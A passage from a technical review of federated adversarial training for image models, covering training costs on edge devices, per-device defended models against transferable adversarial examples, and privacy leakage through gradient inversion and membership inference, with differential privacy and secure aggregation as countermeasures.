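CIFAR-10 is also an easy case because it has the same number of images in every class. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *FedCART* that federated adversarial training methods typically assume this balance in the clients' combined data, and propose a method for data in which some classes are rare.

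### How much time it saves, and on what hardware

These are the training times that Tang and colleagues report, converted to hours. The last column follows from the other two:

| Setting | FedProphet | Speedup | Whole network with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even mix | 26 hours | 2.4× | 61 hours |
| CIFAR-10, mostly weak devices | 50 hours | 1.9× | 95 hours |
| Caltech-256, even mix | 10 hours | 10.8× | 108 hours |
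| Caltech-256, mostly weak devices | 17 hours | 7.7× | 133 hours |

The accuracies come from training real networks, but the times and memory requirements are estimates. The times are for simulated phones and Jetson boards. The team reduced each device's speed and free memory by varying amounts to imitate a user who is playing 4K video or running object detection at the same time.

The comparison also depends on how much memory swapping the alternative does, since avoiding it accounts for almost all of the saving. The ReLU shortcut described earlier would also reduce swapping. The times include computation and storage access but not network communication. FedProphet needs more rounds than whole-network training because each round improves only part of the model, although a client that trains one module also has less to upload.

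The reported 80% memory reduction applies to the weakest device, since prophets use more memory. Whether a device needs the reduction depends on how much memory its apps are allowed. If an app can use 512 MB, the whole CIFAR-10 job fits without splitting the model. The whole Caltech-256 job fits in the 6 GB that Geyko and colleagues had on an iPhone. The limits of 60 and 224 MB describe older or busier devices. On current phones, module-wise training becomes useful for networks larger than these, but nobody in this line of work has yet tested it on such a network.

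### Which parts of FedProphet matter

Prophets make the largest difference. Without them, even the strongest clients train only one module. Removing them cut clean accuracy on Caltech-256 from 45.04% to 14.67%, and the small network had higher clean and robust accuracy with about the same memory. On CIFAR-10, removing them lowered clean accuracy by only six points and robust accuracy by two, and the model still beat the small network.

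Limiting objective inconsistency was not enough by itself for the harder dataset, even though every module had adversarial training. Tang and colleagues draw the same conclusion. For a task with hundreds of classes, the earlier advice to train a small network still holds when all users have weak phones. If a fair number of users have laptops or recent phones, those devices can compensate for the weaker phones. The prophets add almost no time, and with them, training on Caltech-256 with the even mix took 10 hours instead of nearly 12 because it needed fewer rounds.

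The automatic choice of attack size matters mostly on Caltech-256. Without it, the model reached 59.99% clean accuracy, well above whole-network training, but only 10.80% under PGD-20. Evidently, the attacks on the features were too weak, and the later modules learned to classify clean images at the expense of robustness. When most devices were weak, the model without automatic choice similarly reached 53.64% clean accuracy but only 8.06% robust accuracy.

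The proof depends on the strong-convexity term, but the term did surprisingly little to improve robustness. Raising μ from zero to 10⁻⁵ increased robust accuracy only slightly, even though the formula gives no limit on how far an attack can move the first module's features when μ = 0. Larger values reduced that movement, as the formula predicts, but values of 10⁻⁴ and above lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

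Tang and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy with a linear layer is already strongly convex around most inputs. This seems inconsistent with their own remark about blind directions, which exist whenever there are more features than classes. A simpler explanation is that PGD on the next module's features already trains the network to resist the disturbances that occur in practice, whether or not anyone has proved a limit on them.

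Raising the memory limit reduced the number of modules from seven to one, but clean and robust accuracy stayed about the same. The stronger clients, called prophets, were active in that test, so it doesn't show that accuracy would hold up with seven modules if every client were weak.

### Module-wise training of newer models

Recent research also trains other kinds of network one module at a time, but without adversarial attacks. *DiffusionBlocks* (2025) converts standard networks into blocks that can train separately, so with four blocks, only a quarter of the layers need gradients at once. It tests this on classification and on generating data, where a temporary layer that predicts the class would make no sense.

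*Beyond End-to-End* also tries to reduce the time a device spends waiting for weights to move. While the processor works on one layer, the system writes the previous layer back to storage and fetches the next one into a reserved part of memory. This would help only a little in adversarial training of a whole network, because overlapping two jobs saves at most the time the shorter one takes. In the earlier estimate for VGG16, swapping took 3.5 seconds per batch and the arithmetic well under a second, so the device would still wait at least two and a half seconds. Keeping one module in memory for all eleven passes of PGD-10 avoids that wait, and the device could still overlap swapping with computation during the single forward pass through the frozen modules.

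## Giving each device its own defended model

Federated adversarial training normally produces one model for everyone, whether the devices train it whole or module by module. Developers have two reasons to give each device its own model instead. Users' data differ, so a model fitted to one person's photographs can work better for that person than an average model. And, as *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) points out, an adversarial example that fools one device fools every other device with the same weights.

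Fitting a model to its user and stopping an attack from spreading between devices call for different designs. A model fitted to its user can still share most of its weights with other users' models, so an attack on one may work on the others. Making the models different enough to prevent this doesn't necessarily make them suit their users any better.

### Identical copies

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a cross-node attack as one built using one device's model and then used against the models on other devices. They first tested existing defences on a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of fully connected layers. The defences gave some protection when the attacker knew nothing about the target model's weights. When the attacker had an identical copy of the target model, all of them failed except retraining each copy with different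 settings.

In the main comparison, adversarial training had a defence rate of 0% at every attack strength. The defence rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one copy of a model that fail on the others. Most likely the team counted only examples that had already fooled the first copy. Identical copies give the same wrong answer, so even a very robust model would score 0%. The model could still have resisted a good share of the white-box attacks on the first copy, as adversarially trained models normally do. A developer could combine adversarial training, which reduces the number of inputs that an attacker can alter successfully, with different copies, which reduce the number of devices on which each altered input works.

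Retraining stopped only 44% of the examples, and that share fell to 30% as the attacks grew stronger. Results were better in an older paper, *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), which describes cameras and driver-assistance systems that replace their original model with newly trained ones. Examples made against the original fooled the new models only 7 to 17% of the time. Differences in the attacks probably explain much of the gap, because an example that barely fools one network is less likely to fool another.

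*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that retraining the detector from a different random seed made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them. When the attacker also trained several such models and looked for inputs that fooled all of them, the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct one.

### pFedDef and attackers inside the federation

A company cannot retrain a model for every download, but federated clients already do their own training, so each could finish with a different model. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) studied whether having different models stops clients from attacking one another. Their example is a spammer who joins a federation training a spam filter, writes messages that pass his own filter, and sends them to the other members. He behaves normally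 during training, so the server has nothing to detect.

Their defence, pFedDef, combines adversarial training with an existing method called FedEM. FedEM treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying kinds. The clients jointly train one network for each kind, and client c combines the networks' outputs using its own weights π:

$$h_c(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_{c,m}\,h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

With three networks, one client might weight them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In pFedDef, each client also uses PGD to turn part of its data, usually half, into adversarial examples against its current model. It regenerates them only periodically, which takes less computation than attacking every batch. If some clients lack the computing power to run the attack, stronger clients with similar data make more adversarial examples to compensate.

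The team divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained MobileNetV2 for 150 rounds. Each client then ran PGD-10 on its own model and tried the results on every other client. For comparison, the team also ran attacks from an outsider who had trained a separate model:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
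| Federated, ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Federated, adversarial | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Each client alone, ordinary | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Each client alone, adversarial | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Federated adversarial training worked well against outsiders, but accuracy was 47 points lower when the attacker had the same model. pFedDef raised accuracy under attack by other clients from 30% to 48%, but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it raised accuracy under such attacks from 18% to 35%, and clean accuracy stayed at 78%.

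These percentages are not comparable with results at ε = 8/255, because Kim and colleagues limit the overall size of the change rather than the change to each colour value. They also measure clean accuracy on the victim's images but accuracy under attack on the attacker's images. A model fitted to the victim's data may misclassify some of the attacker's images even when they are unaltered, so the accuracy under attack may understate how robust personalised models are.

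However, the attackers in this test didn't use everything they knew. Every client receives the three shared networks, and only the mixing weights π are private. Kim and colleagues tried a joint attack, in which up to three clients averaged the changes they had each computed. It worked better against FedEM but not against pFedDef. A harder test would search for a single change that fools the three networks under any mixture. The 48% also doesn't apply to someone who extracts the victim's own model, including its mixing weights, from the victim's phone.

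pFedDef is demanding for a phone, which has to train, store and exchange three networks. A simpler method in the same paper needs only one. After federated adversarial training, each client trains the shared model a little longer on its own data, so that the copies drift apart. This drift is a nuisance during federated training but useful afterwards. With enough local training, robustness against other clients rose to about the level of pFedDef, although clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted. A phone that adapts a robust model to its owner's photographs would gain some of this protection without any extra work.

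### A different copy for every download

A company can also alter the weights of a finished model before sending it to each user. VeilNN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes three kinds of change:

1. It adds groups of units whose effects cancel in the next layer. For instance, two units could compute the same value and pass it on with weights of 0.7 and −0.7.
2. It randomly alters weights throughout the layer, so that an attacker cannot easily identify the added units and remove them.
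3. It inserts pairs of layers that cancel each other, splits some layers in two and merges others.

Cancelling units and rearranged layers make the model harder to read but leave its outputs unchanged, so they cannot stop an adversarial example from working on another copy. That protection has to come from the random changes to the weights.

VeilNN makes these changes to a layer's singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input in different directions. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the diagonal matrices that hold these values for two copies. Zhang and colleagues state that the chance of an attack carrying over is at most κ cos θ, where κ depends on the task and

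$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}}$$

The formula guarantees little protection when the changes are small. If no singular value changes by more than 10%, cos θ cannot fall below 0.98, and an attack could transfer almost as easily as between identical copies. The evidence that VeilNN works therefore has to come from its experiments.

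At the recommended strengths, VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% of adversarial examples across five attacks. It stopped the most from FGSM (57.71%) and the fewest from PGD (43.74%), so more than half of the PGD examples still worked on other devices. Accuracy on the original task changed by an average of 3.29%. VeilNN did better than retraining, though the share of examples it stopped fell from 57% to 35% as the attacks grew stronger.

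*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, proposes a simpler method called BMO. It splits each row of a weight matrix into a length and a direction, adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction (10% of them in one example), and then restores the original length. Each copy takes one short calculation and no training. Over four types of attack and four models, BMO stopped 68.68% of examples, compared with 22.32% for the best alternative, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. When the team also compressed the models, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits, the share stopped fell to 59.63%.

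Both methods depend on keeping the original model secret. Attackers who had the original fooled VeilNN's altered copies 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for attackers who had only another altered copy. Even if a company keeps the original secret, attackers may be able to reconstruct it by collecting copies. If every copy has the same structure and its own independent noise, as in BMO, averaging 25 copies cuts the noise to about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues define a "strong attacker" who has learned the original model's decision boundaries from many copies. VeilNN's changes to the structure make averaging harder, because the attacker must first work out which weights correspond. An attacker could still search for inputs that fool several copies at once, as in the malware study.

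Giving each device a different model also doesn't protect the device whose model the attacker has. That device may be a fraudster's own phone, running an app that checks faces or bank cards. Distribution is another practical obstacle, because app stores normally send everyone the same package. Each phone would have to fetch its own model after installation.

### Sylva and Lorica: shared features, private classifiers

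Neither VeilNN nor BMO uses any information about the person who receives the copy. *Sylva* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other reason for separate models, which is that users' data differ. *Sylva* and the group's later method, *Lorica*, both start from a pretrained image transformer. Each client trains LoRA matrices, which all clients share, and a final classification layer, which stays private. *Lorica* uses the lighter LoRA-FA for the shared part.

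A round of Sylva's first phase works as follows:

1. The client downloads the shared LoRA weights and combines them with the frozen model and its own classifier.
2. It makes PGD-10 examples from its own images and trains the LoRA weights and the classifier for five epochs.
3. It uploads only the LoRA weights.
4. The server averages them, giving more influence to clients whose weights are close to those of their five nearest neighbours.

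The idea is that users can share the features for recognising attacked images, while each user's classifier adapts to the classes they photograph. The server's weighting makes training more stable, but it gives the least influence to people with unusual data, who have the most to gain from a personal model.

The loss that each client minimises has three parts:

$$L=L_A+\lambda_1 L_S+\lambda_2 L_R$$

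L_A is the error on the attacked images, with more weight on rare classes. L_S measures how much the model's outputs differ between an image and its altered version, and L_R is the squared distance from the shared LoRA weights. In the experiments, λ₁ is 20 and λ₂ is 0.001.

In the second phase, each device works alone to recover clean accuracy. It picks a few layers, freezes the rest, and trains those few on unaltered images. To pick them, it scores groups of layers S by

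$$v(S)=L_{acc}(S)-\beta L_{rob}(S)$$

L_acc and L_rob are the changes in loss on clean and attacked images when the layers in group S change. The best layers to train affect clean accuracy a lot and robustness very little. Layers also influence one another, so changing a layer may barely affect robustness by itself but harm it when other layers change too. Sylva therefore gives each layer a Shapley value, which is its average contribution as layers are added to the group in random order. It uses 300 random orders and then trains the top 3% of layers.

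The parameter β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, β = 1 gave 61.25% clean accuracy and 51.29% under the PGD attack, while β = 20 gave 57.27% clean and 56.87% under PGD. Each phone could use its own value without affecting other phones.

### Results with 15 clients

Qi and colleagues compared Sylva with nine other methods on ViT-B. The table shows the usual federated adversarial training and the strongest competitor, which combines two existing methods, FedProx and Gen-AF. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

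| Dataset and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated PGD training | 39.25% | 45.89% | 42.50% |
| CIFAR-10, FedProx with Gen-AF | 54.70% | 48.52% | 46.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Sylva | 59.03% | 52.88% | 55.03% |
| GTSRB, federated PGD training | 60.17% | 68.34% | 68.98% |
| GTSRB, FedProx with Gen-AF | 79.55% | 69.51% | 69.90% |
| GTSRB, Sylva | 80.49% | 72.63% | 72.40% |
| CIFAR-100, federated PGD training | 12.45% | 25.82% | 25.27% |
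| CIFAR-100, FedProx with Gen-AF | 25.07% | 25.45% | 25.34% |
| CIFAR-100, Sylva | 26.95% | 27.63% | 26.23% |

Sylva's abstract reports gains of up to 50.4% in clean accuracy and 29.5% in robustness. These are relative gains over the weakest competitor on CIFAR-10, where Sylva's clean accuracy of 59.03% is 50.4% higher than the competitor's 39.25%. Sylva beat the strongest competitor by 4.3 points in clean accuracy and 8.8 points under PGD. On traffic signs, the gains were 0.9 and 2.5 points. *Lorica*'s headline gains of 35.3% and 55.0% are also relative to the weakest competitor.

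Some of the numbers in the table look impossible. With federated PGD training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 12.45% on clean images but 25.82% on images altered by FGSM. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a sound attack on the same test images should not raise accuracy. Most of the competing methods have the same problem on CIFAR-100, as does Sylva under FGSM.

Qi and colleagues define robustness only as accuracy on adversarial samples, without specifying which images the samples come from, so robustness above clean accuracy isn't necessarily an error. If they attacked only images that the model had first classified correctly, robustness would be the share of those images still classified correctly after the attack, which could exceed clean accuracy. The usual robust accuracy would then be the product of the two. For Sylva on CIFAR-10, that is 59.03% of 55.03%, or about 32%. The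 strongest competitor would have about 25%, so Sylva would still lead, but with a much lower score than reported.

That reading doesn't explain why Sylva does better on CIFAR-10 against PGD than against FGSM. *Lorica* shows the same pattern. Since PGD should be the stronger attack, this suggests gradient masking or a badly configured test. The paper gives no perturbation limit, and its main results do not include AutoAttack. The other two attacks in the study are SparseFool, which changes a few pixels, and PAP, which uses the public pretrained model to build a single change applied to all images.

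The 59% clean accuracy is also very low for a pretrained model of this size on ten classes. Wang and colleagues kept 85.0% when they adversarially trained the same model on CIFAR-10, though they had all the data in one place, which helps.

The clients also did not differ much from one another. Qi and colleagues divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter makes the division more uneven. They used a parameter of 10 in the main tests and 3 in the most uneven one, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.05 for CalFAT. With a parameter of 10, a class that makes up a tenth of all images typically accounts for 7 to 13% of a client's images. Sylva kept its lead in the more uneven tests, but none of them included a client like a user who photographs almost nothing except dogs.

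The extra weight for rare classes had hardly any effect with such data. For a class with n images, Sylva computes the weight

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

before smoothing and rescaling it. With γ = 0.9, the result is 1 for a single image, 0.15 for ten and practically 0.1 for anything above 50. The clients had about 330 CIFAR-10 images per class, so nearly all classes got the same weight. Changing γ to 0.3 should therefore have made no difference, yet clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.1. Random variation between runs is the likeliest reason. If so, Sylva's lead on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but its lead of less than two points on CIFAR-100 may not be.

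### Timings on a Jetson AGX Orin

Qi and colleagues measured the accuracies on four A100 server GPUs that simulated the 15 clients. They measured speed separately on real edge hardware, including a Jetson AGX Orin, a board with 32 GB of memory that carmakers use in vehicles. The full training run for ViT-B has 50 rounds of five epochs. The totals in this table follow from the measured times for one epoch and one upload:

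| Method | One epoch | 250 epochs | One upload | 50 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training of all weights | 1,130 seconds | 78 hours | 13.8 seconds | 11.5 minutes |
| Sylva | 910 seconds | 63 hours | 0.8 seconds | 40 seconds |
| *Lorica* | about 800 seconds | 56 hours | 0.7 seconds | 35 seconds |

*Lorica* saves about 22 hours of computation but only 11 minutes of uploading, because the test used a fast local network. Uploads would take longer over a phone connection, but still far less time than the hour and a half of computation in each round. At the 5 to 10 MB per second that Xue and colleagues give as typical, uploading all of ViT-B's weights, about 340 MB, would take 34 to 68 seconds. The smaller upload matters more for a user's data allowance, since 50 uploads of the full model use 17 GB, while 50 uploads of Sylva's LoRA weights use about 0.4 GB.

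The 56 hours do not include choosing layers in the second phase. With 300 random orders and at least 12 layers to rank, the device has to evaluate thousands of combinations, each on clean and attacked images. Sylva's results worsened with fewer orders. With 50, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.98% on clean images and 49.24% under PGD.

A phone would need far longer. Qi and colleagues list the Orin at 10.65 trillion operations per second, about five times the speed Tang and colleagues list for a recent phone chip. At that ratio, a 56-hour job on the Orin would take 280 hours on the phone, or nearly 12 days of continuous computation, and heat could double that. Training with five attack steps instead of ten would save nearly half the computation. In Sylva's tests on CIFAR-10, this change lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.03% to 52.16% and raised clean accuracy from 59.03% to 60.64%.

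Qi and colleagues describe a more realistic use in cars. A few well-protected vehicles collect data and train models, which are then sent to other vehicles that drive in similar conditions, such as those in the same region. Each region gets a model suited to its roads and weather, but all the cars that receive it hold identical copies, so an attack built on one works on the rest.

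## What federated adversarial training reveals about private data

All the federated methods so far keep photographs on the device and send weights, gradients or statistics to a server. The device computes those numbers from the photographs, so the numbers carry information about the images. Whoever runs the server may be able to reconstruct images from an update, and anyone with the finished model may be able to tell whose data it was trained on. In the experiments that have compared adversarial training with standard training, adversarial training made both attacks easier.

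### Rebuilding images from a gradient

The server knows which model it sent out and which gradient came back. An attacker there can start with random noise in place of the images, compute the gradient that the noise would have produced, and adjust the noise until the two gradients match:

$$\min_{z}\ d\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z_i,\hat y_i),\ G\right)+R(z)$$

G is the client's gradient, zᵢ and ŷᵢ are the guessed images and labels, d measures how far apart the gradients are, and R penalises unnatural-looking images. The attack works almost perfectly when the client trained on a single image. With a larger batch, the server receives only the average gradient, so recovering each image is like recovering several numbers from their sum. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), the early attacks became less effective above eight images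 per batch. The same survey describes vision transformers, the type of network that *Sylva* and *Lorica* fine-tune, as much more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, got past the batch limit by attacking robust models in two steps. They first recover each image's features, the list of numbers r that enters the network's last layer. That layer has one set of weights W_k for each class k. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k and y is the correct class, one image contributes this gradient:

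$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k}=\begin{cases}-(1-p_y)\,r & k=y\\ p_k\,r & k\neq y\end{cases}$$

The gradient is a scaled copy of the features. When only one image in the batch belongs to class y, the gradient for W_y is that image's scaled features plus stray contributions from the other images.

Suppose a batch holds two images from different classes, and the model gives the first a 30% probability of its correct class and the second a 20% probability of that same class. The gradient for the class is then proportional to −0.7r₁ + 0.2r₂, which is mostly the first image. A model with ordinary training might give the first image a 99% probability of its correct class. The first image's factor would then shrink to 0.01, and a factor of just 0.02 on the second image would outweigh it. Adversarial examples are designed to lower the probability of the correct class, so they keep the first image's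 factor large.

The attacker also needs the labels, and can read them from the signs of the gradient. Features are never negative after ReLU, so only classes in the batch can have negative numbers in their gradient.

In the second step, the attacker searches for an image that produces the recovered features. In an ordinary network, meaningless patterns can produce the same features as a photograph. A robust network has learned to ignore such patterns, so an image with matching features tends to look like the original. The attacker gets the adversarial version of the photograph, which a person can hardly tell from the unaltered one.

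Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, placing each in five random batches and counting the best result. With ResNet-18 and batches of 256, they recovered almost perfect features for about 3,500 photographs from the adversarially trained model and fewer than 1,000 from the ordinary one. Many of the images rebuilt from adversarially trained models clearly showed the object, and one even showed the branches around a bird, while those from ordinary models were uninterpretable patterns. On a measure of visual difference, where lower means a closer match, the attack scored 0.4424 with ResNet-50 and batches of 256, compared with 0.4840 for the best earlier attack with batches of eight.

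Training with a larger perturbation limit or using a less accurate network made the features easier to recover. This is a drawback for phones, which often have to train less accurate networks, although more accurate networks gave cleaner pictures in the second step.

The attack assumes that the client uploads its gradient after a single training step. *Lorica*'s clients train for five epochs between uploads, which mixes the effects of many steps, so a server that collects a gradient after every step is a much greater danger than one that collects weights after several epochs. The attack also assumes that no two images in a batch share a label. A random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes will practically always contain repeated labels, although Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption generally true of ImageNet. Any one image still has a 77% chance of being the only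 member of its class in the batch. With CIFAR-10's ten classes and batches of 32, that chance is 4%, and the attacker would mostly recover blends of several images.

Attacks on ordinary models have since become stronger. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) presents a method for calculating small batches of training images directly from gradients. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that handle large batches, recover text, combine what leaks over many rounds, or use image generators to fill in missing detail. It is an open question whether adversarial training also helps these newer attacks.

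How much private data leaks also depends on the federated method. *Sylva* and *Lorica* keep the last layer on the device, so the server never receives the gradient that the two-step attack starts from. FedProphet may be more exposed than usual, because its clients upload a temporary output layer for the module they train, and that layer's gradient contains the module's features in the same way. Features from an early module keep more of the picture than those at the end of the network. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on module-wise training.

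### Telling whether someone's data were used

Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, the attacker can learn that someone was a patient there. The attacker needs the record and the finished model, which every client in a federation receives.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used a simple attack that guesses an image was in the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. A second version alters the image with PGD before checking the confidence. It usually works better against robust models because they are much more accurate on altered training images than on altered new ones.

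They tested both versions on equal numbers of training and test images, which means that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the better result of the two for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The PGD columns use the same perturbation limit as the model's training, or 8/255 for the ordinary model:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | Correct membership guesses |
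|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 93.74% | 99.99% | 82.20% | 66.54% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 91.19% | 99.89% | 70.03% | 72.43% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |
| TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 87.99% | 76.06% | 46.50% | 67.08% |

At the usual perturbation limit, PGD training made the attacker's advantage over guessing 3.5 times as large as it was against the ordinary model. This training pushes the network to give the same answer everywhere in a small box around each training image, which makes it depend more on those images. Song and colleagues tested this by removing a few images at a time, retraining the network and measuring how much its confidence on the removed images changed. The change was larger for the PGD-trained model.

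TRADES (last row) gave practically the same clean and robust accuracy as PGD training but reduced the attacker's advantage by a third. It fitted the altered training images less closely, and PGD training's closer fit evidently added no robustness on new images.

The result also holds for faces. When models were trained on 1,900 photographs of 38 people, the attacker was right 55.85% of the time with ordinary training and 68.83% with PGD training. The attacker's accuracy rose to 76.05% with one method that trains for a mathematical guarantee of robustness. But on Fashion-MNIST, models trained for such guarantees leaked almost nothing because they fitted their training data poorly.

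*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) confirmed the main finding and also found that adversarial training had little effect on images that an ordinary model had already memorised. The additional leakage came mostly from images that had been fairly safe before, so people with unremarkable data lose protection they would otherwise have had.

More recent work suggests that the danger may be smaller than these percentages imply. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined a leading attack on ordinary models and found that earlier tests had overstated its effectiveness, partly because real attackers rarely face an even mix of members and non-members. If only 1% of the people an attacker checks were in the training set, and the attack is right 75.67% of the time for members and non-members alike, only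 about 3% of the people it identifies as members would be members. The study also found that transfer learning and standard measures against overfitting removed much of the attack's advantage without reducing the model's accuracy.

Adapting a pretrained robust model for a few epochs is a form of transfer learning, so a phone might leak less than the networks in the table, which had fitted their training images almost perfectly. But a phone also has far fewer images, which increases leakage. When Song and colleagues trained a smaller network on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without adversarial training, membership guesses were right 71.50% of the time. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 tests on robust models under the stricter conditions of 2026.

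### Secure aggregation and false updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any single one. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 5 and 3 and agree on 100, the server receives 105 and −97. Neither number alone reveals a client's update, but they add up to 8, the sum of the original updates.

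The attack by Zhang and colleagues would be much weaker if the server received only the sum of the clients' gradients. If ten clients each contributed a gradient from 256 ImageNet photographs, the sum would cover 2,560 photographs, and the chance that a photograph was the only one of its class would fall from 77% to about 8%. A server that secretly controlled nine of the ten clients could still subtract their updates and expose the tenth client's. Membership inference would work as before, because it uses the finished model. Clients also have to compute and communicate more, which *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the obstacles for small devices.

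Masking also prevents the server from checking what each client sends. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clients that train on falsified data, for instance with swapped labels, from clients that falsify the update itself. A server looks for both by comparing updates, which Sen and Dasgupta point out is not possible with masking. Krum and Trimmed Mean, the rules that Zizzo and colleagues tested, require access to individual updates, as does FedRBN when it matches weak devices with similar strong ones.

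*Lorica* also depends on such comparisons. Its server groups similar clients, takes the median of each weight within a group, and discards client updates that are unusually far from that median. Qi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, with 5 to 15% of the devices acting maliciously. Some flipped the labels of their training images and others sent manipulated updates. *Lorica* kept higher clean and robust accuracy than *Sylva* did with either of two standard filters, and its lead grew with the number of attackers.

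The test was small, since 5 to 15% of the standard set-up's 15 clients is only one or two attackers. *Lorica* also did slightly better than *Sylva* without any attackers, so the filter doesn't explain the whole difference. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers who cooperate, or who imitate honest updates, may still get past the filter.

Uneven data make false updates harder to filter out. In a preliminary experiment, Qi and colleagues had one of 15 clients flip its labels, and its update looked much like those of some honest clients with unusual data. Dang and colleagues explain that most filters rely on honest updates being close together. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training generally made clients' models less alike after long local training, which makes that condition even harder to meet. A filter strict enough to block false updates would therefore tend to exclude people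 with unusual photographs as well.

One possible solution is to combine the updates inside trusted hardware on the server, which could check individual updates without showing them to the operator. Sen and Dasgupta note that such hardware slows computation and that some attacks can still extract information from it.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy also protects against membership inference, because it limits how much any one record can influence the model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the training program, and S any set of possible models. The program is differentially private with budget b if

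$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{b}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+q$$

where q is a very small allowance for failure. Papers normally write the budget as ε, the same letter as the perturbation limit. With b = 1, adding a record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With b = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each image, shortens any that are longer than a limit C, and adds random noise ξ to the sum:

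$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\sigma C\,\xi\right)$$

A larger σ means more noise and a smaller privacy budget. PGD's attack steps need no extra noise as long as each attack uses only its own image and the current weights. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it mixes information from all the images in a batch.

A phone would need 1.4 GB to store a separate ResNet-18 gradient for each image in a batch of 32, at about 45 MB per gradient. Processing the images one by one uses less memory but takes longer. Partial fine-tuning makes each gradient smaller. *Lorica* trains about a million weights in ViT-B, so the separate gradients for a batch of 32 take about 130 MB.

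The noise lowers accuracy. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.3% to 70.1% when private training replaced ordinary training of a network's fully connected layers. The private model's decision boundaries also lay closer to the images, so an attacker may need a smaller change to cross one. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) concludes that private training can produce robust models, and examines how the outcome varies with the learning rate and the limit C. The two findings are compatible if poor settings caused part of the damage in the earlier study.

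Federated experiments show a similar loss in performance. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026), the F1 score of a model that detects network intrusions fell from 0.954 without noise to 0.738 with a privacy budget of 1, even after the learning rate had been adjusted to the noise. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more real cases and raises fewer false alarms. The loss may be worse on phones, since Dang and colleagues note that noise does more harm when each client has little data.

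Noise also interferes with the search for malicious clients. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes a federation under attack that used a filter based on Trimmed Mean:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 for the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers, no protection | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Attackers, no protection | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attackers, filter | 76.7% | 0.393 |
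| Attackers, filter and noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The filter recovered about half of the F1 score, but the noise removed most of that gain because Trimmed Mean relies on the order of the clients' values, which heavy noise scrambles. The filter's advantage began to disappear below a privacy budget of about 10, so it worked well only where the formal privacy guarantee was almost meaningless.

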